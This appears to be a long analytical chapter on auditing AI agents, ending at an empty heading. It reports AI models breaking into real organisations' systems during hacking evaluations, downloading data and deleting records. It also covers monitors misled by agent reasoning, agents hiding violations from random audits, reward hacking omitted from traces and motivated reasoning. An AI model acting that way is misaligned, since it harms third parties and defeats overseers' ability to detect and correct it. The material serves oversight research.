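Software can read every record, so it is the obvious tool for finding rare faults. Anthropic began using it this way in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its transcripts after an evaluation.

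Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed, so complaints from them would not have revealed the break-ins. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and even a sample of 10,000 would have missed all six nearly two times in three.

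Anthropic had relied on AI agents to do the search quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, and among them was a fourth incident, from January. Since this incident was not in the original 141,006 transcripts, reading those more carefully would not have revealed it.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

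This null result is reassuring about serious intrusions that appeared in transcripts Anthropic had kept and included, that left a sign the first stage looked for, and that Claude then recognised as serious. It is weak evidence about anything else. The scan found the four known incidents again, which shows that it works to some extent, but four is a small test. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, so the result supports 95% confidence only in a detection rate above 47%. Even that assumes the four are typical, although they are the ones an earlier search had managed to find.

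Reviewers can test the scan by planting known cases of different kinds among the records and counting how many it flags. This is a better test than checking unflagged transcripts by hand. If reviewers opened 299 of those at random and found nothing, they could claim only that the rate was below 1%, which would still allow for over four million bad transcripts.

### Using AI reviewers to find cases or to count them

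Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI models on agent logs that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on how a task is scored, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. They conclude that these models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case.

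Suppose 40 of the 4,000 demands in the invented example are wrong, and a model that flags 80% of wrong demands and 5% of sound ones reads them all. It will flag about 32 wrong demands and 198 sound ones. Caseworkers then have to check 230 files to find 32 errors, and the eight claimants whose wrong demands the model missed will still be asked for money they shouldn't owe.

The auditors can also estimate the error rate from the number of flags. The model flagged 5.75% of the demands, so the estimated error rate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. This is correct, but the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 4% on the agency's files, the model would flag only about 190 demands, and the same formula, still assuming 5%, would give an error rate below zero. Using a model to count faults is therefore much safer when the faults are common compared with false alarms.

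Using models to read every record is also expensive, and the models can be too quick to accept the agent's account. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR found that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of a known incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the targets were simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Auditors should probably scan the records both with and without the reasoning trace.

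### When the chance of an audit deters an agent

An agent that knows auditors will check some of its decisions may behave differently. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to spend hiding it.

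The model builds on a standard idea in the economics of crime. A violation isn't worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. A person's wealth limits the fine they can pay, but the developer of an AI agent writes the training objective and can set the penalty much higher. In the model, rare random audits then deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the auditors will check.

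The lowest audit rate that deters an agent is

(gain − cost of hiding) / (remaining chance of detection × penalty)

calculated for whichever way of hiding makes this largest. To take invented numbers, say a violation is worth 10 points to the agent and the penalty is 100. An audit detects an open violation 90% of the time, but by spending 2 points on concealment the agent can reduce this to 10%.

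| Share of cases audited | Expected points if open | Expected points if hidden | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.2 | 7.8 | Violate openly | 1.8% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 7.0 | Violate and hide it | 1.0% |
| 85% | −66.5 | −0.5 | Comply | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 10% of cases takes five times the work, yet auditors catch this agent less often because the higher rate makes hiding worthwhile. So if audits find fewer violations after an agency starts auditing more cases, the agent may be behaving better or hiding more. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing slightly more than 8% of cases would deter it. But if the agent could erase all the evidence by giving up 2 points, it would come out 8 points ahead whatever the penalty or the audit rate. This is another reason to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it.

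An agent that can easily find out which cases the auditors will open can save its violations for the others. A selection rule as predictable as GPT-6 Sol's would give it that information. Gans and Holden show that when agents can learn this easily, the audit rate can't fall below a certain minimum, however large the penalty, and that rare, severe audits are the most vulnerable.

The paper applies the model to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Only a correct answer earned credit, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than that credit. In the model, an unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse for them than stopping. Giving credit for stopping would have changed this without any extra audits.

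These results are theoretical. Gans and Holden assume an agent that perceives the odds correctly and acts on them, which real agents may not do. They also concede that a formal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options. A benefits agency that buys its agent from a developer doesn't write the training objective, so its audits could deter violations in this way only if the developer used the findings in training.

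## Criteria for judging a chain of probabilistic reasoning

In the invented repayment case, the agent put the probability that the claimant lived with a partner at 0.85. The auditors can check whether the agent's two pieces of evidence, an address record and a utility bill, support a figure that high, and whether 0.85 would be enough to justify asking her for repayment.

The nine criteria below follow from probability theory and decision analysis. A reviewer should apply them in the order given, because an early failure often makes it pointless to apply the later criteria.

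1. The agent answered the right question. The debt depends on where the supposed partner lived during the months in dispute, so his address today may be irrelevant.
2. The evidence is real and complete. Every item the agent cited exists, and it left out nothing it found that pointed the other way.
3. The starting probability is defensible. Before looking at this claimant's evidence, the agent began from a rate that fits people in her position.
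4. The agent weighed each item by how much likelier the item is if the claim is true than if it is false.
5. It did not count the same information twice.
6. It considered other explanations for the evidence.
7. It carried its uncertainty forward from each step to the next.
8. Its threshold for acting suits the costs of the two possible errors.
9. It made any cheap further inquiry that could have changed the decision.

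These criteria also help to describe what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues divide agents' cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Overlooking a record is a failure of observation, misjudging its weight is a failure of understanding, and acting on too low a probability is a failure of decision-making. If an agent reasons well but sends the letter to the wrong person, that is a failure of execution, which none of the nine criteria would catch. The criteria also do not show whether the written reasoning produced the demand, which is a question of faithfulness and needs separate tests.

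### The starting rate and the weight of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

Suppose 5% of claimants who say they live alone actually live with a partner. The starting odds are then 1 to 19. An address record linking the claimant to another adult is 10 times as likely if the two live together, so the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. If the utility bill is also 4 times as likely when they live together, and is independent of the address record, the odds rise to 40 to 19, or 68%.

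The same calculation works with numbers of people. Of 20,000 such claimants, 1,000 live with a partner and 19,000 do not. If the database links half of the 1,000 to a shared address, and only 5% of the 19,000, it produces 500 correct matches and 950 misleading ones. The record is good evidence, but most of the people it links to a shared address live without a partner, because far more claimants do.

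To get from 5% to 85%, the agent would have needed evidence about 108 times more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Its two pieces of evidence together provide a factor of 40 at most. Auditors should also check how much the answer depends on the starting rate.

| Starting rate | After the address record | After an independent bill (4 times likelier) | After a bill that mostly repeats the record (1.2 times) |
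|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 45% | 20% |
| 5% | 34% | 68% | 39% |
| 10% | 53% | 82% | 57% |

The starting rate should come from random checks. A rate taken from past demands that nobody contested would include claimants who paid because they could not face a dispute. If a screening program selected this claimant because of her address record, the right starting rate is the one for people with such records, which might well be 34%. The agent may use that rate, but then it can't count the address record again as evidence.

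Reviewers will rarely have exact likelihood ratios, since measuring them requires past cases in which somebody established the truth. It is therefore fairer to test whether any defensible set of figures leads to 0.85 than to fault the agent for using 12 where a reviewer would have used 10. No combination in the table leads to 0.85.

### Rival explanations and double counting

The factor of 4 for the bill is right only if the bill adds something the address record had not already shown. But the other name might belong to a former partner who moved out and never updated his details, so that he appears both on the bill and in the database. The right comparison is therefore among people who already have a matching address record. If 60% of the 500 genuine couples and 50% of the 950 others have a matching bill, such a bill is only 1.2 times as likely for a couple. That leaves 300 couples and 475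 others, so the probability is 39% instead of 68%.

To weigh the bill properly, the agent has to estimate how often such a bill turns up when there is no live-in partner, which means considering other explanations such as former partners, lodgers, relatives and database errors. If its reasoning trace mentions none of these, the reviewer should ask where the estimate came from.

Evidence against the claim needs the same treatment. Suppose the agent also searched bank records and found no shared account, a result half as likely for people who live together as for people who don't. Even with an independent bill, the probability drops from 68% to 51%. Reviewers would miss this if they read only the evidence quoted in the trace, so they should compare the trace with the full list of searches in the decision record.

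### From a probability to a demand for money

Suppose the agency may reclaim the money only if the two lived together, the law counts them as a couple, and the claimant should have known to report it. The agent gave these 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. As long as it estimated each figure on the assumption that the earlier conclusions were true, the probability that all three hold is

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.476

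The conclusion is more likely false than true, even though each step looks fairly safe. Replacing 0.85 with 0.68 reduces the conclusion's probability to 0.38, and using 0.39 instead reduces it to 0.22.

Whether 0.476 is enough depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the claimant owes the money, W the cost of a wrong demand and M the cost of missing a real overpayment. A demand makes sense only if the expected cost of holding back is greater than the expected cost of going ahead:

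p × M > (1 − p) × W, so p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong demand is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold for making a demand is 4/5, or 0.80. The figure to compare with this threshold is 0.476, which is well below it. A hurried reviewer might use the agent's 0.85 instead and approve the demand, but 0.85 is only the probability that two people lived together.

The four-to-one ratio is a policy judgment about how much worse it is to pursue someone who owes nothing than to miss someone who owes money. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.50, and with a ratio of nine to one it would be 0.90. The agency should choose the ratio before anyone reviews the cases, because someone who sets it afterwards can make almost any decision look right. The threshold is separate from the legal standard of proof, which the agency cannot choose.

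### When further inquiry is worth the cost

An agent that falls short of the threshold may still be able to find out more. Suppose the overpayment is worth £1,000 and a wrong demand costs £4,000. By the agent's estimates, sending the demand has an expected cost of about £2,100, and doing nothing has an expected cost of about £480. An inquiry that settled the matter completely would therefore be worth up to £480, which is far more than a phone call costs.

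An inquiry that can't change the decision is worth nothing. Baron and Hershey's second experiment included an example. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance only to about 17%, so the doctor should not order the X-ray.

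Participants nevertheless preferred doctors who ordered the pointless X-ray. On a scale from −30 to 30, these doctors' ratings averaged 16.8 when the patient turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. Ratings for doctors who correctly skipped the X-ray averaged −1.0 when she was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. Auditors could make the same mistake with an agent that appears thorough because it runs dozens of irrelevant searches.

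In the repayment case, asking the landlord about who lived there would not have been enough. Even if the answer had made it certain that the two lived together, the overall probability would have risen only to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The agent also needed to know what their relationship was and what the agency had told the claimant about reporting changes, and the obvious way to find out was to ask her.

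### Judging by what the agent could have known

Reviewers should apply these criteria to the situation at the time the agent sent the demand, considering both the information it had and the information it could easily have obtained. If the address database had shown for three weeks before the demand that the man had moved out, the agent should have found the entry, but it can't be faulted for missing one added a week after the demand. An agent can search ten databases in seconds, so a reviewer can reasonably expect more checks from it than from a busy caseworker.

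The law also rejects hindsight in several fields. In negligence cases, according to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, courts are supposed to judge defendants by whether their conduct was reasonable, not by how it turned out. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must assess a police officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. The test is objective, so the officer's private motives do not decide the case. This makes the test useful for auditing AI agents, because a reviewer can ask whether the available evidence justified the action without first working out what went on inside the model. However, the Court also made allowance for officers who have to decide in a split second, which would not apply to an agent reviewing months of benefit payments.

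Under the business judgment rule in American company law, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, so they do not normally hold directors liable just because a deal lost money. But the rule protects only directors who informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting with little preparation, even though the price was well above the market price.

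Auditors should be careful about copying the deference in this rule. Shareholders choose to invest, and they want directors to take some risks on their behalf. A benefit claimant has not chosen the agent and gains nothing when it takes risks with her money. Auditors can follow the rule in judging a decision as of the time it was made, without presuming that the agent acted properly.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

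Reviewers have difficulty reconstructing what was knowable at the time. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision itself seem worse after a bad result, as in the ratings of the heart bypass decision.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment on hindsight. Students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. Some read the account without an ending, while others read it with one of the four outcomes presented as the true one. All then estimated how likely each outcome had been, judging from the account. In one group, students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%.

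Fischhoff's six versions of the experiment allowed 24 such comparisons. In every one, the students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an ending shifted their estimates about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of two would under Bayes' rule, even though three of the four endings for each event were false.

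The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. One sentence mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who had read that the Gurkhas won. In an audit, a reviewer who knows that a tribunal rejected the demand may think an overlooked moving-out date was obvious, even though it was one entry among hundreds in the original file.

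Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Relying on the exact size of the 1975 effect would therefore be risky. Studies in which people judge somebody else's conduct are more informative for auditors.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested 76 Stanford students with a case about a city's drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to prevent a flood that would cause $1 million of damage, so the instructions set the threshold for hiring one at a 10% yearly chance of a flood. Among students who took part in a planning hearing before any flood, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Other students heard almost the same evidence at a mock trial after a flood,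 and 57% held the city liable for not hiring one.

The difference is large, but part of it may come from the setting, since being at a trial encourages people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the planners were partly in error. Either way, a city that had followed the majority view at the planning hearing would probably have lost in court.

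Knowing the outcome of a decision can also bias experts who judge it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had suffered harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

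*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a smaller but similar effect in a more recent experiment with 62 general practice supervisors in the Netherlands. The supervisors gave trainees' diagnostic decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Scores of 5 and below meant insufficient performance, so a bad outcome brought the average close to a fail. Most of the supervisors' written comments were about the trainee's process, so an audit report that discusses only process may still have a verdict that depends on the outcome.

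Knowing the outcome can make people misjudge even a clearly sensible decision. In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey described a student who could draw from an ordinary pack of cards or from one of unknown composition, with a red card winning $20. In two of the versions, the student drew from the unknown pack first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was reasonable after a black card, but not after a red one, which suggested that the unknown pack held plenty of reds. Both draws lost in one version and won in the other. Although the switch was sensible in the losing version, 12 of 29 participants became less willing to let the student choose for them and three became more willing. In the winning version, one became less willing and 13 more willing, even though the switch was a mistake.

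### Hiding the outcome and other remedies

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little. In some of the mock trials, Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn participants about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events could have gone. With the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% without it. In *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, Conklin (2022) quotes an earlier conclusion that attempts to find effective remedies "have been largely unsuccessful".

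The most reliable remedy is to hide the outcome until the reviewer has given a score. Courts can rarely do this, because a trial usually takes place only after something has gone wrong. Auditors can do it more easily, especially if they draw cases at random, because reviewers then can't infer a case's outcome from its selection. If every file came from a successful appeal, reviewers would soon guess how the cases had ended.

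A tribunal's ruling can bias reviewers who never see it if somebody who knew the ruling prepared their file. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes this problem in medical trials. A committee may not know which treatment a patient received, but a summary written by a researcher who does know can still bias its verdict. In an audit, reviewers should work from the original record as it stood when the agent sent the demand, without later letters or database entries, or a summary of the dispute.

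The reviewer should score the reasoning before seeing the outcome. Afterwards the reviewer may add comments, but the first score stays on file. The comments can record what the reviewer learned from the outcome, and anyone can see how much it changed the reviewer's mind.

When the reviewer already knows the outcome, for example because the case has been in the news, the best option is probably to ask them to write down specific reasons why it might have gone differently. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the studies that succeeded in reducing hindsight bias made participants write such reasons down, while the jurors in their own study only had to think about alternatives. They knew of no method that removed the bias completely. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of doctors in acute care, suggests that more detail about a case may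 make things worse by giving reviewers more places to look for confirmation of a bad ending.

Auditors should also score each criterion separately, because good writing can make weak support hard to notice. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 language model responses, mostly to naval and military scenarios, on six scales. About 15% of the responses seemed plausible, helpful and easy to act on but gave little indication of their sources or assumptions. Those responses would probably have passed if they had received only one overall mark. Separate scores make the weakness visible, but reviewers may still disagree about it.

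### How far reviewers agree

Hospitals have for decades asked experts whether past decisions were good enough. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer published a study of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, with the subtitle "Preventability Is in the Eye of the Reviewer". KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the reviewing doctors thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but classed only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. The stricter question thus reduced the number of apparent errors by almost three quarters.

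The study appeared during a public argument about how many Americans die from medical mistakes. A commentary from APSF (2001), a US foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, objected that the reviewers might have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that the problem was less serious than people said. It also noted that 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study. Two groups of reviewers can reach similar totals but disagree about which cases to count.

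Researchers measure this kind of disagreement with a reliability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* found values of 0.27 in Britain and about 0.23 in the United States for judgments of whether a death was preventable. Almost all earlier studies of this kind had found values between about 0.2 and 0.3.

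More reviewers help, but only slowly. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' ratings (r) is 0.25, the average rating of four reviewers has a reliability of 0.57. Reaching 0.80 takes twelve reviewers, and few agencies would pay that many people to read each file.

Reviewers can agree about most cases and still have low reliability. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, single reviewers had a reliability of only 0.14, yet 80% of all ratings were zero, meaning not preventable at all. The reviewers mostly agreed that the deaths were not preventable, but they differed about the few suspicious cases that an audit is meant to find.

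For the same reason, a simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two auditors each fault 20 of the same 400 demands, but have only six of them in common. They agree on 372 demands, or 93%. If each had picked 20 at random, they would have been expected to agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.26

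An audit report should give both figures, along with the number of cases that the reviewers faulted in common.

Judgments of AI output are no more consistent. On a related measure, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the rating scales used by Nias and colleagues scored between 0.04 and 0.23. Raters agreed most about whether a response supported action and least about how clearly it expressed uncertainty. Nias and colleagues interpret the low figures as a sign that the responses were open to different readings. That may be right, and the small, uneven pool of raters also makes the figures imprecise. Even so, an auditor can't base a serious finding against an agency on a single rating that another competent reviewer would probably not repeat.

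Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, ask how many reviewers must find a fault before it is probably real. We can answer this for the invented agency with Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of its demands are faulty, and a reviewer detects 80% of faulty demands but also wrongly faults 5% of sound ones. One reviewer's finding has a likelihood ratio of 16 and is right only 46% of the time. If a second reviewer independently finds the same fault, the probability rises to 93%. Two reviewers who both know about a bad outcome are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Auditors who treated their findings as independent would make the same mistake as the agent made with the utility bill.

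### Whether sound reasoning excuses bad results

These criteria could let agencies off too easily, since an agency could defend a long series of wrong demands by pointing to a tidy calculation behind each one. As a first safeguard, an audit should report the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the result as separate findings. A verdict on the reasoning does not settle what the claimant owes. If she lived alone, the agency should cancel the debt even if the agent reasoned perfectly.

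The second reply is that repeated bad outcomes are evidence about the process. Baron and Hershey accept this use of outcomes, as does Fischhoff. Suppose a sound process would get 15% of its demands wrong and a faulty one 40%, and the auditors initially put the chance that this agent's process is faulty at 10%. One wrong demand should raise that chance to 23%, which justifies a closer look but little more. If they then draw 20 new demands at random and establish that eight were wrong, that result is about 39 times more likely under the faulty process and would, on its own, raise the original 10% to 81%. A neat calculation in each file would then do little to show that the process was sound, because the numbers that went into it are probably wrong.

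This works only if the auditors choose the demands without regard to outcome, so eight successful appeals out of 20 would not qualify. The errors also need to be reasonably independent. If all eight came from one out-of-date database, they are better evidence about that database than about the agent's reasoning in general, although the agency still has to fix the database and look for everyone else affected.

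A single bad outcome can also expose something the reasoning left out. If a wrong demand leads to a claimant's eviction, the auditors should check whether the agency included that risk when it decided that a wrong demand is four times as bad as a missed overpayment. If it did not, and the risk was foreseeable, the threshold of 0.80 was too low from the start.

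## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the action

In the invented repayment case, the agent's trace cites an address record and a utility bill, gives three probabilities, and ends with a demand for repayment, even though the agent's own figures imply that the claimant probably owed nothing. The agent may never have multiplied the three probabilities together. It is also possible that the probabilities did not affect the decision, and that the agent would have pursued anyone whom the database linked to another adult. In that case, auditors who mark the trace are assessing text that had little to do with the decision.

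This can happen because a language model's internal calculations don't appear in its trace. The model writes the trace a word or part of a word at a time, and for each one it runs a long calculation on the instructions, the documents and the trace so far. What it has already written influences what it does next, but the instructions and documents also influence it directly, so a detail such as the claimant's postcode could push the agent towards a demand without being mentioned in the trace. Training won't necessarily correct this, because developers may reward only right answers, not accurate accounts of how the model reached them.

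### Hints that models used without mentioning them

Researchers can measure such omissions if they plant the influence themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace would mention it. After the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer on average, so auditors shouldn't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

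In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of tasks, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned this in under 2% of its traces. These models are old, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current agents. The experiments still show that a plausible trace can omit the deciding factor.

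The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from incidents, where nobody planted the cause. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an AI agent's attack on a real software project with several models. In runs where the model continued the attack, 11% to 57% of traces, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm. The traces without it weren't necessarily unfaithful, since a model that never considered harm would have no such reasoning to report. Traces may also be getting harder to read. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

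### How Anthropic came to withdraw its first reading

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 all happened during hacking exercises. According to their instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their traces, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

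Anthropic withdrew this reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the models' own statements. AISI had been more careful about its own incident. In August, its researchers left open how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

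The September assessment examines three models in depth:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its practice target and broke into unrelated systems nearby. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

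Anthropic made only a preliminary assessment of a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task before and during its break-in. For the other three incidents, the investigators, like the auditors of the repayment demand, had a written explanation for each act and had to find out whether it was the real one.

### Reading the trace and questioning the agent

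Close reading requires only the record and is good at finding contradictions. At one step, Mythos 5 noted that a website's defences against bots looked like those on the real internet. At the next, it reasoned that publishing its package on a real site would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was a simulation. It never systematically tested whether the internet was simulated.

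Reviewers can also check whether the mistakes in the reasoning tend to favour one conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave, when asked, for treating a real programmer as part of the exercise. The most common was that the programmer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many real programmers keep such files, so finding one barely helps distinguish a real project from an exercise (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Some answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic world, although it really was 2026. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the task continue.

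Innocent mistakes would normally go in both directions, so a one-sided pattern suggests that the agent settled on its conclusion before reasoning towards it, which Järviniemi and colleagues call motivated reasoning. Auditors of the benefits agency could check a few hundred files to see whether nearly all the agent's errors favour a demand. They would have to rule out other explanations, such as a database with errors that also favour a demand.

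Summaries complicate an audit in two ways. First, when an agent's working memory fills up on a long task, it writes a summary and continues from that. In the AISI incident, the agent's summary called real people "personas", and every later step started from that label. Auditors should therefore read these summaries as part of the reasoning. Second, a separate model may summarise the agent's reasoning for outside readers. In AISI's replays, between 15% and 45% of transcripts with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, contained what looked like a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarising model produced these refusals. If so, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent had objected to the task.

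Investigators can also question the agent by cutting off the recorded run at some point, inserting a question and letting the same model answer. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. When the question came shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, the figure was near zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

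The answers depend heavily on how investigators ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told that no operator would read the reply. When investigators asked why it was continuing despite the possible harm it had admitted, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. When investigators asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. The concession might be a truthful correction, or the model might be yielding to a pointed question.

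An answer of this kind is new text that the model produces after the event, and the model may have no better access to the cause of the action than the auditor has. In separate tests, Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

### Replaying the decision with changed evidence

Investigators look for causes by returning to a recorded point just before the action, changing something and running the agent again many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, strong signs that the internet was real should have made it less likely to attack. Anthropic ran this kind of test on all three models.

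| Model | Change to the recorded run | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Traces noting that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but steps outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never published by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
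| Internal research model | None | It stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | It stopped in 0% |
| Internal research model | A sentence in its trace stating that the target was real | It stopped in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | It acted against the company's system in about 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | It acted in about 67% |
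| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in about 23%, nearly always just reading |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It acted in 0% |

The added signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore probably not what allowed the attack, at least until the evidence was conclusive.

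By contrast, a single sentence in the internal research model's trace could make it stop in every replay, so what it wrote about the target clearly affected what it did. But the reasoning that led to its written conclusion was flawed. When Anthropic replayed the long passage in which the model weighed whether the internet was real, the model decided wrongly 75% of the time. A trace can thus be faithful and still contain biased reasoning, so auditors have to test faithfulness separately from soundness.

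Opus 4.7 had written in its trace that the company was real and belonged to the exercise. In the replays, evidence about permission made a large difference and evidence that the company was real made almost none, which fits the trace well. But although the model relied on having permission, it questioned who owned the system, or whether it was allowed in, in only 1.5% of replays.

Replays also pointed to a possible cause that appeared in none of the traces. Without a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task, Mythos 5 never stopped. When investigators added one immediately before the next step, it stopped in 90% of replays, but when three more of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already doing so, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

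All these runs were artificial to some extent. In replays of more than one step, a Claude model made up the results of the agent's tools. Some replays also began after the agent had already taken harmful steps, so it may partly have been continuing what it had started. AI graders classified most of the runs. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

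### How many replays an audit needs

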